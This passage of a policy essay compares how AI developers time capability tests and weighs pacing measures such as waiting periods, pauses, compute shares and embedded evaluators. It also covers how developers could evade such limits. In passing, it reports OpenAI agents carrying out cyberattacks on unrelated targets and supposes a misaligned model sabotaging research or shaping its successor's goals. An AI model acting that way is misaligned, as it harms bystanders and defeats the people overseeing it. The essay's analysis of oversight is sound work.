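Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it couldn't predict progress well enough to set one. According to the changelog in its current policy, it also extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left teams less time for thorough tests and better methods. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders could no longer calculate how large a safety margin Anthropic was leaving.

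A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy kept part of the earlier approach. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This resembles the time-to-limit rule, since the developer takes smaller steps as it approaches the limit. However, the restriction was optional, and the footnote didn't specify how close to the threshold a model had to be.

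Since February 2026, Anthropic has scheduled its risk reports by calendar time, publishing one every three to six months. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old when the next report appears. At 29 points a year, capabilities would advance about 17 points in that time.

This gap is shorter in two cases. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In both cases, the company judges what is significant.

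By February 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped its sixfold interval and instead promised to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities". That version's threshold for AI research included a doubling of the 2020–24 rate of progress as an example, but the current version's threshold has no number.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model. If a model sets off an alert but is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but the framework gives no response time, so outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is far enough from the critical level.

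NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains neither the sixfold rule nor a fixed testing interval. Instead, NAVER assesses each service by its field of use, how widely people use it and how much harm it could do. NAVER argues that testing a single model is no longer enough because its products now combine several models, including some from other companies. This approach suits a company concerned mainly with its own services, but NAVER's framework no longer includes monitoring of how fast the underlying models improve.

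| Policy | Test after | Alarm distance | Growth left in the worst case | Current approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× effective compute, or 3 months | 6× | 1.5× | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6× | Possibly none | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release |
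| NAVER, 2024 | 6× performance, or 3 months | None | Unknown | Impact assessment for each service |

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union takes a more systematic approach to timing. In July 2025, the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act's rules for these models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

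METR (2025) turned the code's requirements into a model framework that developers can adapt. Four of its elements concern timing:

- **Risk tiers:** the developer divides each risk into tiers based on capability, and describes the safeguards each tier requires.
- **Forecasts:** it estimates when its models may reach higher tiers.
- **Trigger points:** it decides in advance when, during development and deployment, it will run quick evaluations and full ones.
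- **Safety margins:** it leaves room for error in its evaluations.

The code lets developers define trigger points by date, training compute or stage of development, among other things. The quick evaluations can be automated, but according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The safety margin must allow for capabilities the tests missed and for capability gains after the assessment. When developers decide which risks count as systemic, they also consider whether a risk could materialise too quickly for safeguards to keep up.

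A developer that follows the code therefore already has most of what the time-to-limit rule needs. The next tier is the limit, and the forecast gives the time until the developer reaches it. The developer then only has to estimate how long that tier's safeguards would take to put in place. The forecast can be a probability distribution, which suits the rule better than a single date. If a developer forecasts a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, and the safeguards take six months, it has a 20% chance of being late even if it starts now.

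The code's main weakness is that developers define their own tiers and decide which trigger points and margins are appropriate. A company that tests after every fourfold increase in compute and one that tests every six months could both argue that they comply. But developers must give their frameworks to regulators, who could compare the forecasts in them with what happened. After a few years, regulators would know which developers tend to reach a tier earlier than predicted and could ask them for wider margins.

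### Jumps that the rule catches and misses

The time-to-limit rule handles steady acceleration well. If the slope grows by half every year, an acceleration rule that requires it to double within a year never fires, while the time-to-limit rule fires somewhat late. A developer that measures its slope over the past year will underestimate the current speed, so an alarm meant to come six months before the limit comes about four and a half months before it. Increasing the measured slope by a third would correct this.

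Abilities that appear between two tests are a much bigger problem. Suppose three successive models score zero on a simulated cyberattack and the limit is a 50% success rate. The slope is zero, so the estimated time to the limit is infinite. The fourth model then scores 60%. A reserve large enough to cover such a jump would have kept the alarm on permanently.

Measuring the steps of a task separately, which makes some jumps easier to forecast, can help here too. Suppose a model's reliability on each step of a ten-step attack has risen from 80% to 85% in a year, and errors on different steps are independent. Its success rate on the whole attack has then risen from about 11% to 20%. If the success rate kept rising by the same amount each year, the developer would appear to have 41 months before it reached 50%. But a 50% success rate requires only 93.3% reliability on each step, which the model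 will reach in 20 months if per-step reliability keeps rising by five percentage points a year. Measuring steps separately doesn't help with a skill whose components nobody has identified.

The rule also needs a number for L, because without one nobody can calculate the distance to the limit. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a number for autonomous replication, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. The current policy describes its thresholds in words, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

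A rough estimate of the limit L can still be useful. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's unreleased model from November was at 0.732. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months, but at its earlier rate, it would take about 17 to 28 months. With a six-month response time, the rule fires at the 2026 rate but not at the earlier one, wherever in that range the limit is set, so uncertainty about the slope matters far more here than uncertainty about the limit.

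Speed matters even if the limit is very uncertain. A developer might think the dangerous level is anywhere from 5 to 20 points away, with every distance equally likely, and need six months to respond. Its response would then have a 17% chance of being late if capability rises 15 points a year, and a 63% chance if it rises 29. This is a good argument for keeping a rate trigger when nobody can agree on a dangerous level.

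A surprise rule needs only a forecast, not a limit or a slope, so it still works where the time-to-limit rule fails. It can't warn of a skill before it appears between two tests, and if the skill is already past a known limit, a level trigger will detect it anyway. The surprise rule is most useful when a new skill is still below the limit or has no agreed limit. When the rule is triggered, the developer can no longer rely on its estimate of the slope, or perhaps on its reserve for jumps.

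Anthropic's first policy required the company to write internal forecasts of a model's capabilities before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were only meant to inform executives and the board. A developer could turn them into a surprise rule by comparing them with the results. If a model far exceeded its forecast, the developer could double its reserve and halve the interval between tests until it could explain the gain.

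## Pauses, waiting periods and pace limits as responses

Testing more often is about the mildest response to a surprising gain. A developer could also restrict what its staff do with the new model, stop a training run or, together with its rivals, slow the whole industry down. Some of these measures take effect only when a trigger fires, after someone has measured unusually fast progress. Others are limits that apply all the time to keep progress from becoming that fast. A trigger places little burden on developers until it fires, but it fires late and sometimes wrongly. Limits avoid the detection delay, though they restrict developers even when progress is ordinary.

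Limits attracted much more attention in the second half of 2026. That summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing usually means something milder than a pause. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

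### Six responses in order of cost

| Response | Main cost | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluation | Staff time and some computing | When the results arrive |
| Notifying outsiders | Some loss of secrecy | At once |
| Restricted internal use | Some teams work without the new model | When the evaluation clears the model |
| Waiting period | All capabilities research relies on older models | On a fixed date |
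| Paused run | Idle chips and a later release | When the safeguards are ready |
| Cap on progress | Capabilities the developer could have had | When whoever set the cap raises it |

The order is approximate, since a nine-month wait would be more disruptive than a two-week pause. A single surprising score can justify the first three steps because taking them by mistake does so little harm. Notification takes especially little effort, and it means an outsider can check whether the developer follows up on the alarm.

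A cap on progress is hard for one developer to adopt alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Developers can't easily agree on a cap among themselves either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He did not want to halt training.

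The September essay called for limits on "unchecked" progress without saying how they would work. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details of the speed limit: a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

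Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

The company also postponed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic plans to use the time to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against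 misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as letting safety and security measures keep up with development.

Anthropic announced these measures 20 days after declaring that it had met its twofold-acceleration threshold, but none of them depends on a measured speed. The 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, including one that arrives exactly on trend.

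### How a wait works without an alarm

Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It adds a delay to every round of recursive self-improvement.

Suppose the next model requires a fixed amount of research. Staff work at speed v_old with help from the older model and at speed v_new with help from the new one. Without a wait, they would do all the research at the new speed. With a wait of W days, they work at the old speed for the first W days, so the next model arrives later by

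delay = W × (1 − v_old / v_new)

If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did, a 60-day wait delays its successor by about five days. The delay is 20 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 40 days if it makes research three times as fast. The wait therefore causes the longest delay when the new model would have sped up research the most, and nobody has to measure the speedup. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept such a rule because they expect it to change little. This point comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who work mostly at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

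The formula assumes that building the next model takes longer than the wait. If research became much faster than that, the wait would limit the number of rounds instead. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most six rounds a year. A 90-day wait would allow at most four, and a 14-day wait at most 26.

A waiting period also gives testers time to examine the model before it can influence its successors. A misaligned model could sabotage research or shape the next model's goals to match its own, if it is capable enough.

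A waiting period does not limit the size of a single gain. If a larger training run or a human researcher's new idea produces a jump in capability, the wait affects only what the developer can do with the new model afterward. Level triggers and surprise rules would still be needed to detect dangerous skills the model may already have.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effects of waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are midpoints of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait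 assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Because both analyses rely on one model, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

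Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he wants. In their results, each day of waiting produces 2.6 days of delay with a 14-day wait but only 2.1 with a 60-day wait. Even at the second rate, a full year of delay would require a wait of almost six months, or longer if the returns keep diminishing. The proposal would let the agency extend the wait, but it doesn't specify what evidence should prompt an extension.

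Postponing the training run gains even less time by this measure. Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A six-week postponement has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it can use any better methods the company has found since November, and so make up most of the lost time.

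The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic, which said it delayed to improve security and alignment. If thieves would have stolen the model without the extra protection, the six weeks are worth far more than three days of slower progress. Amodei also called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. But the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals much more than it slows AI progress overall, so other developers may be reluctant to copy it.

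Häggström, a mathematician and prominent critic of the race to build superintelligence, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Suppose Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI. Six waits would then add 84 days, under Häggström's generous assumption that no progress happens during them. By the formula above, if research went 1.5 times as fast with each model as with its predecessor, the six waits would add only 28 days.

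Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. He argues that a company that believes it might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Amodei argues that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by example, and that this works better for the leading company but still works somewhat for others. The argument depends on whether rivals follow. Amodei has found that a few job candidates who choose an employer for its safety practices can persuade rival companies to take an interest in those practices. But a 60-day wait would set rivals back much more than most such practices do.

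### Ways around a wait

During a waiting period, staff can continue their research with the best model that has already completed its own waiting period, which may be only slightly weaker. They can also prepare experiments and start them all on the day the wait ends. Developers could similarly get around a limit on pretraining loss by turning to reinforcement learning. Restricting one input or method slows progress only to the extent that others can't replace it.

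A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a more precise design that closes this gap:

1. The developer regularly takes checkpoints during training and files a hash of each with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the exact weights, so the developer can't swap in another version later.
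2. For a set number of days after filing, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety tests. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90.
3. The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

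The third step compares each checkpoint with the last cleared model, so small improvements add up. If "substantially" meant 5 index points and each checkpoint gained 2, the third checkpoint would be 6 points above the last cleared model and would have to wait. This condition measures how much capability has risen but not how quickly, so it is neither a rate trigger nor an ordinary level trigger.

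Under annawang's proposal, developers could keep training a model during its waiting period. annawang allowed this because blocking further training would encourage developers to take fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking training would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, which could make the capability jump in the next run larger. Anthropic's postponed run could have this effect on a small scale.

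The hardest part of enforcement is probably separating permitted from forbidden work. The 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities, but a study of why a model makes mistakes may improve both its safety and its capabilities. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to tell whether a model is assisting with AI research. They would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if the exceptions made the rule too easy to evade.

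### Competition with China

A slowdown in the United States could allow Chinese developers to catch up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would still need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of its progress comes from imitating American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, and it would have less to copy.

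On these estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait seems tolerable, since it would delay the automation of white-collar work by no more than about five months. A delay of one or two years would use up the United States' whole lead over China. Poor security also weakens the case for rushing, because if China can steal an American model soon after it is finished, the United States gains little by reaching a dangerous capability first.

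Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

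Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about how long alignment will take. Domestic rules could provide most of an extra year for that work, but not a decade.

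### Designs that depend on measured progress

The AI Futures Project's proposals from August 2026 are more varied than Amodei's. Lifland and colleagues describe them as tentative, and would start with the simplest:

- **Temporary pause:** companies stop improving their best models, including internal ones. A government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers.
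- **Minimum shares of computing power:** companies use at least 70%, for example, to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
- **Older models only:** companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Maximum risk:** outside assessors estimate the danger of each company's operations, and the company must stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

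The minimum shares come closest to a response based on speed. The government would measure the capabilities of internal models with something like the ECI, preferably including secret benchmarks, and adjust the shares if progress were too fast or too slow. Even if the measurements were poor, the original shares would still slow progress, so a measurement error would do less harm than with a trigger that does nothing until it fires. The publication rule would discourage companies from disguising capabilities research as safety work, because their competitors would get the results too.

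A fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Lifland and colleagues would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and better models could help with safety research. Raising the shares as capabilities grow would correct this, but it requires reliable measurements. The maximum-risk rule could account for all of this, and in August Lifland and colleagues considered it the ideal system if assessors could apply it well. By December, Lifland favoured capping the computing power used for AI research over blocking models until their safeguards catch up.

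Pachocki's "common limits" depend on the level a model reaches, not on how fast it gets there. Making further progress conditional on good enough monitoring addresses the right problem, since monitoring could fail even if progress were slow. But OpenAI has not published a test for when monitoring is good enough.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides measures for slowing AI development into three types. Input limits restrict resources such as computing power, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht recommends combining them in sequence, because each has serious weaknesses and input limits seem fairly easy to game. He also wants the details ready soon, because he expects politicians to use whatever is available once fast progress alarms them. Without a better plan, he thinks they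 might shut down a company or ban new models.

Of Leicht's three types, only speed limits require someone to measure how fast AI is improving, and one commenter quoted by Mowshowitz had no idea how anyone would do that. A limit on the total gain in a period would be easier to apply than one on acceleration, because it needs no baseline and no estimate of AI's contribution. Suppose the limit is 10 index points in any six months and the gain between two models has a measurement error of 2.1 points, as in the earlier example. A developer improving by 29 points a year would gain 14.5 points in six months, exceeding the limit by more than twice the measurement error.

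However, the developer would discover that a model exceeded a limit on measured progress only after training and testing it. Such a limit therefore works partly like a trigger, and it needs a rule for models that exceed it. For instance, the developer might have to lock up the model until the next period, with the excess counting towards that period's allowance.

| Measure | Depends on measured speed? | Condition for resuming |
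|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | 14 days have passed |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | No | 60 to 90 days have passed, or longer if the agency decides |
| Anthropic's postponed run | No | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| Temporary pause (Lifland and colleagues) | No | Another of their rules is ready to replace it |
| Minimum shares of computing power (Lifland and colleagues) | Partly | The government lowers the shares |
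| Older models only (Lifland and colleagues) | No | The model is nine months old |
| Maximum risk (Lifland and colleagues) | Only through the risk estimate | The estimated risk is below the limit |
| Pachocki's common limits | No | Developers can understand and monitor AI well enough |
| Speed limits (Leicht) | Yes | Enough time has passed for more progress |

### Who could lift a restriction

A restriction with a fixed end date is easy to verify and can end without anyone's permission. But it ends even if the tests have found a problem or haven't finished. A restriction that lasts until the developer has met a condition avoids this, but someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and a developer that judges its own progress has a strong interest in deciding that it has. Anthropic's postponed run has this weakness. The company hasn't published a standard that would let outsiders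 predict whether training will start in January.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. He calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The proposed law would require every frontier developer to admit them, and would let the government block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

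In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who depend on the developer's voluntary cooperation have no such power. METR's experience at Anthropic supports the objection, since it could examine the evidence but could not publish most of what it found most informative. A law could fix this by letting evaluators give a regulator all the relevant information, including what they must keep from the public.

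Lifland supports the government's power to block models but expects disputes over almost every use of it, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Clear numerical rules would be harder for an official to abuse. Lifland and colleagues note that a limit on computing power applies equally to every company, whereas a biased assessor could penalise one company and present the bias as a judgment about risk.

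Evaluators can prepare before a law is passed. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants third parties to start measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and the use of computing power now, as the technical foundation for a possible pause. The same records would help evaluators verify an alarm. Evaluators could repeat the test on fresh questions, compare the result with the developer's written forecast, and check the logs for whether anyone had used the restricted model for research.

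The evaluators would then report the facts, and a separate agency could decide whether to lift the restriction. If an unexpected jump triggered the restriction, it would be reasonable to require the developer to have safeguards that suit the model's new capabilities, with some margin for further gains. The developer should also understand the jump well enough to explain it and correctly forecast the results of further tests. If it hasn't met both conditions by a set date, the restriction should continue, because otherwise the developer could get it lifted just by waiting.
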